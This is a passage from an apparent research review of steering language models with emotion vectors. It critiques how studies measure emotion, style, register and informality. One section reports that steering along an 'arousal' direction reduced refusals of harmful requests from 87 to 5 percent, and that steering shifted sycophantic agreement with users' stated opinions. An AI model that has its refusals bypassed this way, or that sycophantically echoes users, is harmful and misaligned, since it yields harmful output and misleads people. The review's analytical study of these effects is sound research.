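| Fear | 0.15 | 1.17 | 1.02 | 2.17 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 1.57 | 1.53 | 4.03 | 0.41 | 2.17 |
| Sadness | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 1.26 | 1.87 | 2.30 |
| Sadness | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1.28 | 3.23 |

The top row averages the six copies of the unsteered text.

The fear, sadness and disgust vectors meet both parts of the standard, but the anger vector doesn't. At 0.25, readers found text steered towards disgust just as angry as text steered towards anger, and at 0.15 they found it slightly angrier. The anger vector also raised disgust from 0.73 to 2.57. The two vectors may share vocabulary, since insults and swearing are plausible in both kinds of Reddit comment. They may also share an emotion, since people are often angry about what disgusts them.

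At the recommended strength, the anger vector's largest effect is to reduce joy, which falls by 0.85 points, while anger rises by 0.64. Readers rated the resulting text equally joyful and angry.

Still, the vectors do not all make the text generally unpleasant. The sadness vector at 0.25 raised sadness by two points and left anger and disgust unchanged. This also counts against the idea that steering only makes text more intense, because intensity alone would not raise sadness without raising anger. But the result is compatible with steering that changes only style, if each emotion has its own way of writing. If sad comments on Reddit are slow and plain and angry ones are full of insults, two purely stylistic vectors would each mainly raise the score for their own emotion.

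### Good news, bad news and neutral words

Wang and colleagues measured their 91.22 percent success rate on 480 new events. They removed the instruction that named the emotion and added the vector at the last token of the user's message. The success rate was highest for happiness, at 99.6 percent, and again lowest for surprise, at 67.7 percent.

Steering toward anger succeeded for 448 of these 480 events, a third of which were good news and a third bad. Even if all 32 failures were replies to good news, the model answered at least 128 of the 160 pieces of good news angrily, so it was not just reacting appropriately to the events.

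The result didn't hold for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, where the vectors produced happiness and surprise more than 92 percent of the time but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model expressed those four emotions in 87 to 96 percent of replies when prompted to. The team's other method, which boosts selected neurons and attention heads, also produced disgust in Qwen 100 percent of the time. The vectors or their strength may not have suited the model.

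In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Xiuwen Wu and colleagues built their vectors from single words. For each emotion, they took up to ten associated words, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy, found the sparse-autoencoder features that were active on them, and added the directions of the most characteristic features. Single words have no sentence length or punctuation, so the vectors are unlikely to have picked up a habit of clipped sentences from them, though they may well have picked up emotion vocabulary.

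The researchers prompted Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to write a sentence about each of 400 neutral words, such as "conduct", and increased the steering strength in four steps. A classifier's average score for the requested emotion rose steadily in both models. In some longer examples, steering changed more than the wording. One prompt described a painting that had moved the speaker deeply. Without steering, the model praised the painting, but with the anger vector it wrote "This isn't art, it's an insult!"

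The paper covers English and Chinese, but the scored steering test used only English words. For Chinese, Wu and colleagues give three example replies. An athlete who has just won sounds sad, as requested, and somebody watching a horror film sounds excited, but a scientist receiving a Nobel Prize sounds lonely when the requested emotion was confusion. Wu and colleagues describe the vectors for these examples as English in one place and as specific to each language in another. If the vectors were English, the examples would be some evidence that they are not tied to English vocabulary.

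In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 began to produce Chinese words when he steered it strongly. Steering towards hostility produced a word for "invade", and steering towards desperation produced one for "searched". He infers that the vectors encode the experience of an emotion rather than its name. However, he matched the words to the emotions after seeing them, and they appeared at strengths where Qwen's text was becoming incoherent.

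These results would mean little if an arbitrary vector worked as well. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. They steered Llama 3 8B Instruct, choosing each method's settings so that the text stayed reasonably fluent. A classifier found the requested emotion in 4.3 percent of unsteered replies, 3.3 percent of replies with a random vector and 52.7 percent of replies with a vector made from a difference of averages. An ordinary instruction to express the emotion did better, at 69.3 percent.

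### What the classifiers and judges measure

Diallo's, Wu's and Jeong's teams all used the same classifier, *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, which is hosted on Hugging Face. It is a small language model, trained on labelled text from six collections, that labels text with one of six emotions or "neutral". It is right on 66 percent of test examples, compared with 14 percent for guessing.

One of the six collections is GoEmotions, the Reddit comments that Diallo and colleagues used to make their vectors. If angry Reddit users have an irrelevant habit, such as writing in capitals, both the vector and the classifier can reflect it. Steering would then add capitals, and the classifier would count them as anger. Diallo's human ratings guard against this. Wu's vectors came from word associations, so they don't have this problem, but Wu's team collected no human ratings.

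The classifier also can't give two emotions high scores at once, because its scores are probabilities that add up to 1. If the score for disgust rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the other six scores together must fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Diallo's team found that scores for unrequested emotions mostly stayed flat or fell, and took this as a sign that the classifier is highly selective. Wu's team found similar decreases. But because the scores must add up to 1, much of this pattern would appear even if the text had become both angrier and more disgusted, and Diallo's readers did see such mixtures.

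When the classifier must pick one emotion, it sometimes picks a different one from the emotion readers see most. For text steered towards anger, the classifier's anger score never rose much above 0.2, while its disgust score rose from about 0.2 to more than 0.5. At the higher steering strengths, readers noticed both emotions but rated anger higher.

Diallo and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.776 between readers' ratings and the classifier's scores, ranging from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Their abstract describes it as agreement about quality, but they calculated it from ratings of emotional intensity. For each emotion they correlated only eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength, and any two quantities that rise steadily over eight steps will correlate strongly. The steering strength itself,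 which contains no information about the text, correlates with readers' average ratings about as well as the classifier does for disgust (0.97 versus 0.985), fear (0.97 versus 0.973) and sadness (0.98 versus 0.971), and better than the classifier does for anger (0.96 versus 0.758).

These correlations therefore can't show that the classifier would agree with readers on how to rank two texts steered at the same strength. That agreement matters most for separating emotion from style, which would require comparing, for example, an angry reply written in calm sentences with an irritable-sounding reply about nothing in particular. A classifier that had mainly learned to detect emotion words, exclamation marks or general intensity could still produce the rising curves in these studies.

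In an example from Guardieiro and colleagues, a user asks how the model defines art. The model, moderately steered towards sadness, replies that art can be "a reflection of the pain, sorrow, and struggle" in people's lives. The words "pain", "sorrow" and "struggle" could give this reply a high sadness score, but many people who aren't sad would say the same thing about art.

In Jeong's check of his own source passages, the classifier agreed with the intended label for 14 of 15 passages about basic emotions, but for only 13 of 45 about subtler ones. It has no categories for most of the subtler emotions, so a low score for text steered toward one of them may not show whether steering worked.

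A large language model can judge more flexibly, but its judgment depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to decide whether the text's "STYLE" matched the target emotion, with a focus on tone and attitude, so the 91 percent is a score for emotional style. The judge also gave only a yes or no for the requested emotion. The same reply could therefore have counted as both angry and disgusted, and the success rate can't show how specific the vectors are. It also doesn't show how many unsteered replies would already have passed, since an ordinary congratulation on good news might well count as happy.

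The same team's method of boosting neurons and heads raised Llama's score for surprise from 67.7 to 100 percent. The team cites spontaneous exclamations such as "Whoa?!" as evidence that the emotion is natural. A judge of style would also look for such exclamations, and a stricter judge might have required some sign of what the speaker found surprising.

### Scores that rise by construction

Some researchers measure success by how far the model's activations lie along the emotion vector. If *v* has length 1 and steering adds *c* units of it to an activation *h*, the new position along *v* is

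(*h* + *c**v*) · *v* = *h* · *v* + *c*

Steering raises the score at the steered layer by exactly *c*, whatever *v* represents. A random vector, or one that made the model write about an unrelated topic, would raise it by the same amount. A later layer could cancel some of the change, so a score taken there is not completely determined by *c*, but it still measures the effect of the intervention on the activations rather than the emotion in the text.

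Jeong used a score of this kind to compare nine small models. He steered each one at every layer and recorded how far its activations moved along the direction for the target emotion. Steering towards happiness, for example, produced a change of +16 in base Llama 3.2 3B and +7,591 in base Gemma 3 1B. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Gemma was hundreds of times more responsive.

Jeong attributes much of the range to anisotropy, meaning that all of a model's activations point in nearly the same direction. He ran twenty unrelated factual sentences through each of four models and measured the average cosine similarity between the sentences' activations. It was 0.686 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and 0.988 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. He argues that when activations are so closely aligned, a small shift in them can produce a large change in score.

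The equation above also suggests a simpler cause. Jeong scaled each push to the activation's length, so at a strength of 0.02, an activation of length 100 gets a push of 2 units per layer, and one of length 10,000 gets a push of 200. A model with longer activations will therefore show a larger change even if the emotional effect on its writing is the same.

He tried to correct for anisotropy by dividing each change by 1 minus the model's average similarity, but this made the problem worse. For happiness, the instruction-tuned Gemma's change is about 190 times the instruction-tuned Llama's before the correction and about 5,000 times after it, because Gemma's change is divided by 0.012 and Llama's by 0.314.

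Larger changes in the emotion scores did not produce better text. GPT-2's scores for the emotions it was steered towards rose by between 56 and 88, and it wrote coherent text in a new tone. Gemma 3's scores changed by thousands, and its text collapsed into repetition such as "contentment contentment". Jeong therefore ran the external classifier on the text, and its ratings moved in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons. This is modest evidence of an effect, because any movement in the expected direction counted as a success and chance alone would have produced about 20.

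Wang and colleagues' experiments identifying emotion neurons have the same weakness. They selected neurons that push activations along an emotion direction, boosted them, and reported that activations moved along that direction. On Qwen, boosting sixteen neurons per layer raised the anger score by 109 and the happiness score by 146, while boosting ten attention heads per layer raised them by 213 and 136. When the team boosted neurons and heads together at double strength, 87 percent of the replies expressed happiness and only 18 percent expressed anger, even though the two emotions had looked about equally easy to induce based on the earlier scores.

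### Changed wording and changed events

Steering changes the facts in Diallo and colleagues' sample texts, although they define style as how something is said and compare it to a filter that leaves the facts alone. Given a prompt about a typical family day in the 1980s, the unsteered model describes a breakfast of bacon and toast, an office job and an evening of board games. With anger at 0.2, the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, the mother does the laundry by hand, and the father comes home exhausted and drinks beer in front of the television.

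In the angry version, the family's circumstances have changed and now give a reader something to be indignant about. The sentences are mostly plain and even, with no exclamation marks or swearing, and nobody says that they are angry. A vector that contained only an agitated way of writing would be unlikely to produce this.

The joyful version, at 0.3, changes both wording and events. It opens with "The 1980s!" and includes "lots of fun!", and the father, who went to the office in the unsteered version, spends the afternoon at the park with his family. The researchers chose these examples, and each is a single reply, so they don't show how often steering changes events rather than only wording.

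Readers gave each text one score per emotion, which combines their reactions to changes in events and changes in wording. The large increases for disgust and fear could come mostly from unpleasant events, mostly from vivid or coarse wording, or from a mix that varies by prompt. Adding more readers would make the averages more precise but wouldn't separate the two effects.

Rewriting the texts could separate the effect of emotional content from that of style. An editor could retell the events of the angry reply in the wording of the unsteered one, and vice versa. Readers would then rate the anger in all four versions. If the ratings followed the events, the vector would be working mainly through emotional content. If they followed the wording, it would be working mainly through style, even though the original ratings had shown a clear and specific increase in anger.

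## Naming an emotion and showing it

Emotion vectors raise the probability of emotion words, which could explain much of their effect on a text. Researchers can also steer models along directions that change how a scene is narrated without making words for an emotion more likely. There is evidence that the two kinds of direction are separate, but it comes from small samples, and changing how a scene is narrated may also change the emotion a reader perceives.

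### How a vector can work through word probabilities

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the logit lens to twelve of their vectors. These are some of the tokens that five of the vectors affect most:

| Vector | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | desperate, urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing, enjoyed |
| Guilty | guilt, conscience, shame | calm, interrupted, surprisingly |
| Loving | loved, treasure, a heart symbol | supposedly, presumably, allegedly |
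| Calm | relax, thought, enjoyed | desperate, a swear word |
| Surprised | shock, fragments such as "incred" and "stamm" | dignity, tonight, glad |

Some of these words name the emotion, but "bankrupt" describes a situation that might cause it. Writers use "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly" to distance themselves from a claim, so the "loving" vector affects the writer's stance as well as the feeling expressed.

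A vector can change a whole reply through such words alone. If a steering vector *v* reaches the end of the network unchanged, and ignoring a final rescaling step, it adds α(*v*·*u*) to a token's score, where *u* is the vector that the model uses to score that token. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens *a* and *b* is then multiplied by

exp(α *v*·(*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ))

Suppose that after "The delay was", the unsteered model gives "unfortunate" a probability of 20 percent and "outrageous" 2 percent. If steering raises the score of "outrageous" by 2 relative to "unfortunate", the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and "outrageous" becomes almost three-quarters as likely as "unfortunate". Once the model has written "outrageous", the most natural continuation is a complaint. The events and arguments in the rest of the reply can therefore turn angry too,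 even if the vector only changed the probabilities of a few words. So a changed plot, like that of the 1980s family who could no longer afford new clothes in the steered version, doesn't prove that the vector affects anything beyond word choice.

When a model reads, though, its emotion representations depend on more than vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a user who reports feeling an emotion with one who reports not feeling it. In early layers, the emotion word activated the emotion's vector to a similar degree in both cases, but by the late layers the activation in the negated case had fallen almost to zero.

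In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without using any emotion words. One describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn beside a photograph. He gave the scenes to six versions of Llama and Gemma. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. The classifiers gave 24 equally detailed scenes with no emotional content an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, so they weren't just detecting vivid writing.

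Classifiers were slightly worse at identifying which of eight emotions a text expressed when it contained no emotion words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.933 and 0.989 on scenes without emotion words and at least 0.999 on texts with them. Classifiers trained on the texts with emotion words scored only 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes, while those trained on the scenes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. A direction learned from text full of emotion words therefore seems to include some of that vocabulary. In four of the six models, the activations also grouped more by which collection a text came from than by its emotion. Keeman attributes this to the emotion words, but one collection was crowdsourced and he wrote the other himself, so they may also differ in style.

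### Features that promote an emotion's words

Presa and de Oliveira looked for directions that do the naming. For both Llama and Gemma, they used public sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features, trained on activations from about halfway through the network. They call a feature that promotes the vocabulary of an emotion a "naming-gate", and they searched for one in three stages:

1. Apply the logit lens to every feature and record the 25 tokens that it promotes most.
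2. Have a language model rate from 1 to 10 how well those tokens match the emotion.
3. Steer with the best candidates, and have five language models each pick the dominant emotion of the resulting scene from a list of twelve. A scene counts as a success if at least three of them pick the intended emotion.

The last stage matters because the words a feature promotes poorly predict the emotion in the text it produces. A feature that promotes "comedy" and "comedian" got a perfect rating for amusement, but two of the three scenes it produced conveyed embarrassment. A feature for "beauty" also got a perfect rating, but it produced awe instead of aesthetic appreciation. The feature that worked best for awe promotes "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact", none of which names the emotion.

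Of the twelve features Presa and de Oliveira chose for Llama, seven clearly promote words for the emotion or closely related words. The features for horror and satisfaction mostly promote word endings: "-lessly", "-fully" and "-fulness" for horror, and "-fully", "-edly" and "-ful" for satisfaction. Presa and de Oliveira suggest that these endings lead the model to words such as "fearfully" and "contentedly". But "-fully" is on both lists, and each feature still produced its own emotion in all seven of its scenes, so later layers must be doing something with these features that the logit lens doesn't show.

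In other cases, steering seems to have produced only emotion words. Steering Gemma with its anger feature on French, Spanish and German prompts produced loops of "and" and "angry", which the judges still classified as anger. Reply (d) in the hotel example illustrates this. An envy feature in Gemma also passed at a very high strength by producing envious words without a coherent scene.

### From telling to showing

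Writing teachers advise students to "show, don't tell", which means conveying a feeling through bodies, objects and the senses instead of stating it. To find a feature for this, Presa and de Oliveira wrote 60 scene prompts and had each model narrate every scene in three conditions. They let the model narrate freely, told it to avoid clichés, or told it to show emotion through bodily reactions and sensory imagery without naming it. In each model, one feature stood out as much more active when the model showed emotion this way than when it narrated freely. The instruction to avoid clichés did not activate the feature strongly, so it doesn't just respond to fresher writing.

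They then steered with this feature while the models wrote about two people breaking up over dinner. Gemma's writing changed from figurative to concrete. Its unsteered scene has dancing shadows and a red sauce "like a pool of blood". The steered one opens with the clink of silverware and the hiss of a steamer, and then a man pushes away an untouched plate of pasta.

Llama's example is less convincing because the steered text still names a mood, which showing is supposed to avoid. The unsteered text mentions "the weight of uncertainty", while the steered text has a "melancholy veil" and shadows in the couple's hearts that "weighed heavy". The claim that the feature turns telling into showing is based on samples like these, without a count of emotion words or a judge's score. The effect did grow with steering strength, until Llama's prose began to resemble an academic paper with citations.

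The three instructions differ in both style and content. A clenched jaw or a cold plate is part of what happens in a scene, so a feature that makes words for bodies and objects more likely changes both.

Presa and de Oliveira's 24 minimal pairs control for this better. The two versions in each pair have the same content and no emotion words, but only one uses a literary technique. Twelve pairs test defamiliarisation, which describes a familiar thing as if it were strange, and twelve test deep point of view, which narrates from inside a character's mind. The search found a Llama feature for defamiliarisation that produced the technique in 7 of 10 cases. Candidate features for deep point of view drifted into defamiliarisation instead. The researchers suspect that deep point of view depends more on sentence structure than on vocabulary, and that a single feature may not capture sentence structure.

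So a steerable direction for a way of writing can be defined without emotion vocabulary. However, the pairs don't test showing an emotion versus naming it, so the experiment with the cleaner design isn't the one that studies the more relevant feature.

### Strict and lenient judges

Presa and de Oliveira tried to cover all 27 emotions in a list by the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner. Both models produced the twelve they started with. Results for the other fifteen depended on the question put to the judges:

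| Question | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scene "primarily express" the emotion? | 14 | 3 |
| Could it "plausibly evoke" the emotion? | 13 | 11 |
| Which of the fifteen emotions is dominant? | 15 | 11 |

Adding the original twelve to the bottom row gives the paper's headline totals of 27 for Llama and 23 for Gemma.

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Before asking the lenient question, the researchers tried more steering strengths on the seven emotions that Gemma had failed to produce, so some of its improvement from 3 to 11 comes from better settings. But the models also write differently. Llama used emotion words 1.89 times as often as Gemma, and for six emotions, including fear and nostalgia, Llama named the emotion and Gemma never did. The judges' agreement about Gemma's scenes was 0.28 when they had to decide what a scene primarily expressed and 0.53 on the lenient question,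 where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

A strict judge may give higher scores to text that names an emotion. If steering makes one model write "she was afraid" and another describe a hand shaking on a door handle, the first model could score higher because of its style, even if both scenes frighten a reader equally.

The full coverage of 27 emotions depends partly on features for first-person voices. For eleven of the additional fifteen emotions, steering Llama with a single emotion feature was enough. Joy required combining the excitement feature with one for a reverent, grateful first-person voice. Adoration, disgust and empathic pain passed the forced choice with features that the researchers had catalogued as first-person voices, not emotions. The feature used for disgust also strengthens phrases such as "As a language model".

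Presa and de Oliveira calculate that random judging would produce about 0.0001 false successes across the fifteen emotions. This assumes that the five judges guess independently, but judges who read the same scene tend to agree. If they always agreed, a feature unrelated to the intended emotion would still match that emotion in two scenes by chance about once in 225 attempts. Trying eleven unrelated features for one emotion would then give a false success about 5 percent of the time, and trying several strengths would raise that rate further. The main emotion features are less likely to be false successes, since many also promote words that fit the intended emotion. The voice features lack this additional evidence, and no human readers checked any of the judges' verdicts.

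### When a style feature changes the perceived emotion

The most direct evidence on whether showing changes the emotion a reader perceives comes from the combination of features that produced adoration in Llama. When the researchers combined a romance feature with the reverent voice, the scene expressed adoration according to 12 of 15 verdicts and joy according to 8. Adding the showing feature, which was chosen for its effect on style, made the perceived emotion more specific, leaving adoration at 12 and reducing joy to 3.

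This is a small result, because the fifteen verdicts are five judges' opinions of three scenes. The combination was also the best of five the team tried, and when judges had to choose one emotion from fifteen, it passed in only one of the three scenes. The paper doesn't report how joy changes when a random feature of the same size replaces the showing feature, or how judges rate the emotion of scenes steered with the showing feature alone.

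When the team added the reverent voice to other emotions, fear became more contemplative, but anger and horror stayed raw. If other style features also affect some emotions more than others, no general rule will describe how much style affects perceived emotion, and researchers will have to test each emotion separately.

### The word-level account of refusal and agreement

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Lihao Sun and colleagues argue that word probabilities also explain why emotional steering changes what a model agrees to do. They made a difference-of-averages vector for each of 27 emotions, using neutral texts as the baseline. They had the model rate the emotions' names for valence and arousal, then combined the vectors' main components into the two directions that best reproduced those ratings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the emotions' positions along these directions correlated with the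 ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and formed a rough circle, as in psychologists' diagrams of emotion.

Those correlations come from the same 27 ratings the researchers used for fitting, so they are bound to be high. In a separate test on 44,728 English words that people had rated, the correlation was still reasonably high for valence, at 0.71, but only 0.23 for arousal.

Steering along the arousal direction nevertheless had large effects. At the highest strength, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87 to 5 percent, although 29 to 71 percent of outputs were broken at that strength. Arousal also affected sycophancy, measured here as how often the model's answer to a multiple-choice question matched an opinion that the user had stated:

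| Questions | Lower arousal | No steering | Higher arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| Philosophy | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Language-processing research | 84% | 97% | not given |

Valence had less consistent effects. Steering towards unpleasantness cut agreement on politics from 78 to 47 percent, but agreement on the research questions fell whichever way the team steered. Steering along random directions had almost no effect.

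Sun and colleagues explain these effects by "lexical mediation". The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77 percent of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant replies, while many compliant replies began with "Here". If steering makes "Here" more likely and "I" less likely at the start of a reply, the model may comply because it has started a compliant sentence. When arousal was raised moderately, the share of harmful requests for which a refusal word was the most likely first token fell from 91 to 68 percent, and refusals fell from 86.5 to 59.5 percent. These figures fit the explanation, but the opening word could also have changed because steering had already made the model more likely to comply for some other reason.

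To test whether the words cause the refusals, the team froze the scores of 21 typical refusal and compliance tokens at the values they had at the start of the reply. This gave the following refusal rates:

| | Normal generation | 21 typical tokens frozen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% | 26.0% |
| Slightly lower arousal | 90.0% | 44.0% |

Freezing 21 random tokens made no difference. In the table, steering added 3.5 percentage points to refusals in normal generation and 18 points with the typical tokens frozen, which doesn't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the steering effect collapses when those tokens are frozen. If they recorded the frozen scores with steering already switched on, those scores would already include part of its effect, and the test couldn't separate the effect of the words from that of the steering.

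The random tokens are also a weak control. "I" has a very high score at the start of a refusal, so freezing its score at that level could push the model to write "I" repeatedly, and the resulting text might not count as a refusal. Most random tokens have low scores at the start of a reply, so freezing them would do little.

The evidence from inside the model is mixed too. Sun and colleagues projected the output vectors of tokens typical of refusal and compliance onto the valence and arousal directions. On average, refusal tokens lie at −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, and compliance tokens at +0.012 and about 0. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the gap in valence is about three times the gap in arousal. If steering worked mainly by promoting these tokens directly, valence should control refusal better than arousal, but the experiments found the opposite. The paper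 gives the angle between the two groups as 256 degrees, which would make arousal the larger difference, but the coordinates imply about 197 degrees.

The team also identified the neurons that most strongly promote refusal words. The top 50 tend to point towards low arousal, as predicted. Switching them off reduced refusals by only about 2 percent, and switching off the top 500 reduced them by about 5 percent, while switching off random neurons changed them by up to 0.5 percent.

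All six ordinary emotion vectors that the team tested increased refusals, which is a further problem for the account. The model rated joy and excitement as very pleasant and high in arousal, so steering towards them should have reduced refusals. At a strength of 0.30, joy instead raised refusals from 86.5 to 95.5 percent, and excitement raised them to 93.8 percent. One possible reason is that each emotion vector includes whatever distinguishes emotional texts in general from neutral ones. The researchers removed this shared component before they fitted the valence and arousal directions.

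Steering therefore plausibly affects refusal partly through word choice, but word choice has not been shown to explain the whole effect. The evidence for this explanation is even weaker for sycophancy, because the freezing test covered only refusal and a model can pick a multiple-choice answer without using any of the relevant words.

### Arousal as expressiveness

A direction labelled "arousal" may reflect how expressively a text is written more than how excited anyone in it is. In Sun and colleagues' logit-lens results, steering towards high arousal promoted "Here", "Yes" and the double asterisk that marks bold text, and steering towards low arousal promoted "no". None of these words describes excitement, and bold text is formatting.

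Sun and colleagues' arousal scores were also not specific to the arousal direction. Steering along that direction raised the average score by up to 0.50 on a five-point scale, while steering towards pleasantness raised it by 0.49. They point out that people tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing. A scorer trained on human ratings would learn the same pattern, so a higher arousal score could reflect emphatic wording of any kind.

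Researchers often include expressiveness in their definitions of arousal in text and speech. The instructions in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) describe very aroused speech as "animated, intense, or highly expressive". *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) suggests that intensifiers, exclamation marks, capital letters and repetition might distinguish excited text from merely happy text. These are all features of style, and a writer can add them to a sentence about a neutral subject, such as a bus timetable.

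Expressive writing is also a poor guide to what the writer feels. *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational agent that responds to its users' emotions, compared arousal estimates from transcripts of users' speech with the users' own ratings. The correlation was 0.236, and it was 0.016 for scores based on a standard list of rated words. One participant complained that the agent took her emotions as "way too extreme", and another said that venting isn't the same as being angry.

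Language models differ from one another in a similar way. *REGARD* (2026) compared how models write about people, countries, organisations and other subjects. The models it classes as expressive wrote more intensely than the evasive ones, scoring 0.12 to 0.23 higher for arousal in all six categories. They were about as favourable towards their subjects, with differences in valence close to zero.

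Hollowell's finding that arousal depends little on vocabulary supports the view that an arousal direction represents emotion. But van der Ben and colleagues' results with two sets of stories suggest that the network could still be responding to how a passage is narrated. To show that the direction represents emotion, researchers would need to find that it responds more strongly to a calm account of an emergency than to an excited account of an ordinary breakfast. Without that evidence, it is safer to interpret the direction as representing expressiveness.

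### Steering informality

Researchers can also steer a style they identified without emotion labels. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied informal language in Gemma 2 9B. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian in which the same word has either a literal or a slang meaning, such as "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". A feature that responds only to the slang use therefore can't be detecting the word itself.

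For each language, the researchers listed the 100 features whose activity differed most between slang and literal uses. Ten features at layer 20 were on all three lists. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was less than one feature and the largest was seven, so an overlap of ten is unlikely to be a coincidence.

They averaged the ten directions into one vector and steered completions of 20 sentence openings in nine languages, while GPT-4o-mini scored the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. A negative correlation means that the text became less formal as the strength increased:

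| Language | Correlation between strength and formality |
|---|---|
| English | −0.51 |
| Russian | −0.51 |
| Hebrew | −0.40 |
| Japanese | −0.51 |
| Thai | −0.50 |
| German | −0.46 |
| Amharic | −0.44 |
| Hindi | −0.43 |
| Georgian | −0.33 |

The researchers found the features using only English, Russian and Hebrew, so the effect carries over to languages with different vocabularies and scripts. The correlations are moderate, partly because some openings lead to more formal sentences than others regardless of steering. In a test with only three widely spaced steering strengths, the English correlation was −0.79, compared with an average of 0.01 for vectors made from random features. The random vectors didn't change formality even at the extreme strengths, which rules out general disturbance of the model as the cause. The judge's scores are less reliable in some languages. They correlated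 with a human rater's scores at 0.77 in English but only 0.37 in Russian, and nobody checked them in five of the nine languages.

This is about as close as anyone has come to steering style alone, but it still involves emotion. The two strongest features promote "dudes" and "vibes", but also "awesome" and "coolest", which express enthusiasm. Slang uses of "fire" and "sick" are usually compliments, while the literal uses describe disasters and illness. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses can differ in affect and doubt that register can be strictly separated from meaning, because speakers create an informal register partly through the emotions they express.

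Their style vector may therefore include some emotion, much as an emotion vector can include some style. When they steered "Yo, that party was" towards formality, the model continued "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", and towards informality it continued "LIT last night!" Both speakers enjoyed the party. The study didn't score emotion, but the capitals and exclamation mark would probably give the informal version a higher score for excitement.

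## How steering changes the register and organisation of text

Steering often changes how formal, consistent and well supported a text is, even when the vector is unrelated to emotion or style. The main evidence comes from Adarsh and colleagues, who steered three models towards and away from opinions and dispositions and compared the answers on fifteen features of discourse. Such shifts accompany steering in general, so a less formal or less organised reply under an anger vector is weak evidence that the vector encodes a way of writing. No published study appears to have made the same measurements for emotion vectors.

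### Fifteen features of discourse

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the 8,284 questions came from eleven datasets. Each dataset tests one opinion or disposition, such as whether the model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, or whether it condones physical force. None of the datasets is about an emotion. Every question has two opposing answers. Like many emotion vectors, each vector is the difference between two averages, one over questions followed by one kind of answer and one over the same questions followed by the opposing kind.

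For each question, the model wrote one answer without steering and eight with it, at four strengths in each direction. A second language model, acting as a judge, compared 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and listed 1,028 candidate differences. Many were duplicates, and one person merged and pruned the list to 26 features. The judge then scored both answers in each pair on all 26, from 0 for absent to 2 for strongly present. A human annotator scored 120 of the pairs, and the team kept the 15 features on which the judge and the annotator agreed well enough about the direction of the change.

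"Well enough" was a modest standard. For twelve of the features, agreement averaged 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and emotional tone barely qualified at 0.41. The features that failed include hedging, persuasion, the use of examples and "prioritization" (how far the order of the points conveys emphasis). The 26 features did not include headings or lists. The study is therefore better evidence about register and argument than about layout.

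The other three features, ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor, each appeared in fewer than 15 percent of the pairs checked. For these the team used a different statistic, which came out close to 0.9. But because the features are so rare, an annotator who marked every pair "no difference" would agree with the judge at least 85 percent of the time. The high figure may mostly reflect agreement about texts that contain none of these features.

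### What changed

The team ran 495 tests, one for each combination of model, dataset and feature, and found a significant difference in 424. Ambiguity rose in 94 percent of its tests, contradiction in 91 percent and metaphor in 76 percent. Repetition rose in 61 percent, mainly in Qwen and Gemma.

Steering lowered formality in 46 percent of tests and raised it in 30 percent. It lowered the use of evidence in 49 percent and raised it in 33 percent. Qwen gave more reasoning and context when steered, while Llama and Gemma gave less. Changes in technical terminology and emotional tone varied in direction. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that steered text is less formal, offers less evidence and uses less terminology.

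The overall rate of 86 percent probably makes the changes look more pervasive than they are. The features were listed because the judge had noticed them changing in a sample of the same answers, so it isn't surprising that they changed in the rest. With the thousands of pairs a dataset can supply, even a slight average shift is also statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for ambiguity and contradiction, because when two answers differed, the steered one usually had more of both. The direction was much less consistent for metaphor.

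In one published example, Gemma was asked whether it would say that it is very organised and likes things in their proper place. Without steering, it replied that it has no personal preferences. With steering, it replied "That statement is something I would say!" and later added that it would "definitely" say it. The judge scored emotional tone at 0 for the first answer and 2 for the second. So a vector made from questions about tidiness and diligence can raise an emotion score, just as an anger vector might lower formality.

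A fluency check would miss most of these changes, since no feature's correlation with perplexity exceeded 0.38. Correlations with word count were higher, reaching about 0.6, so an answer that seems to lose reasoning or context may do so partly because it is shorter.

### What a shift reveals about the vector

Suppose that steering at strength α changes some feature of the text by roughly

Δ(α) = *p*α + *q*α²

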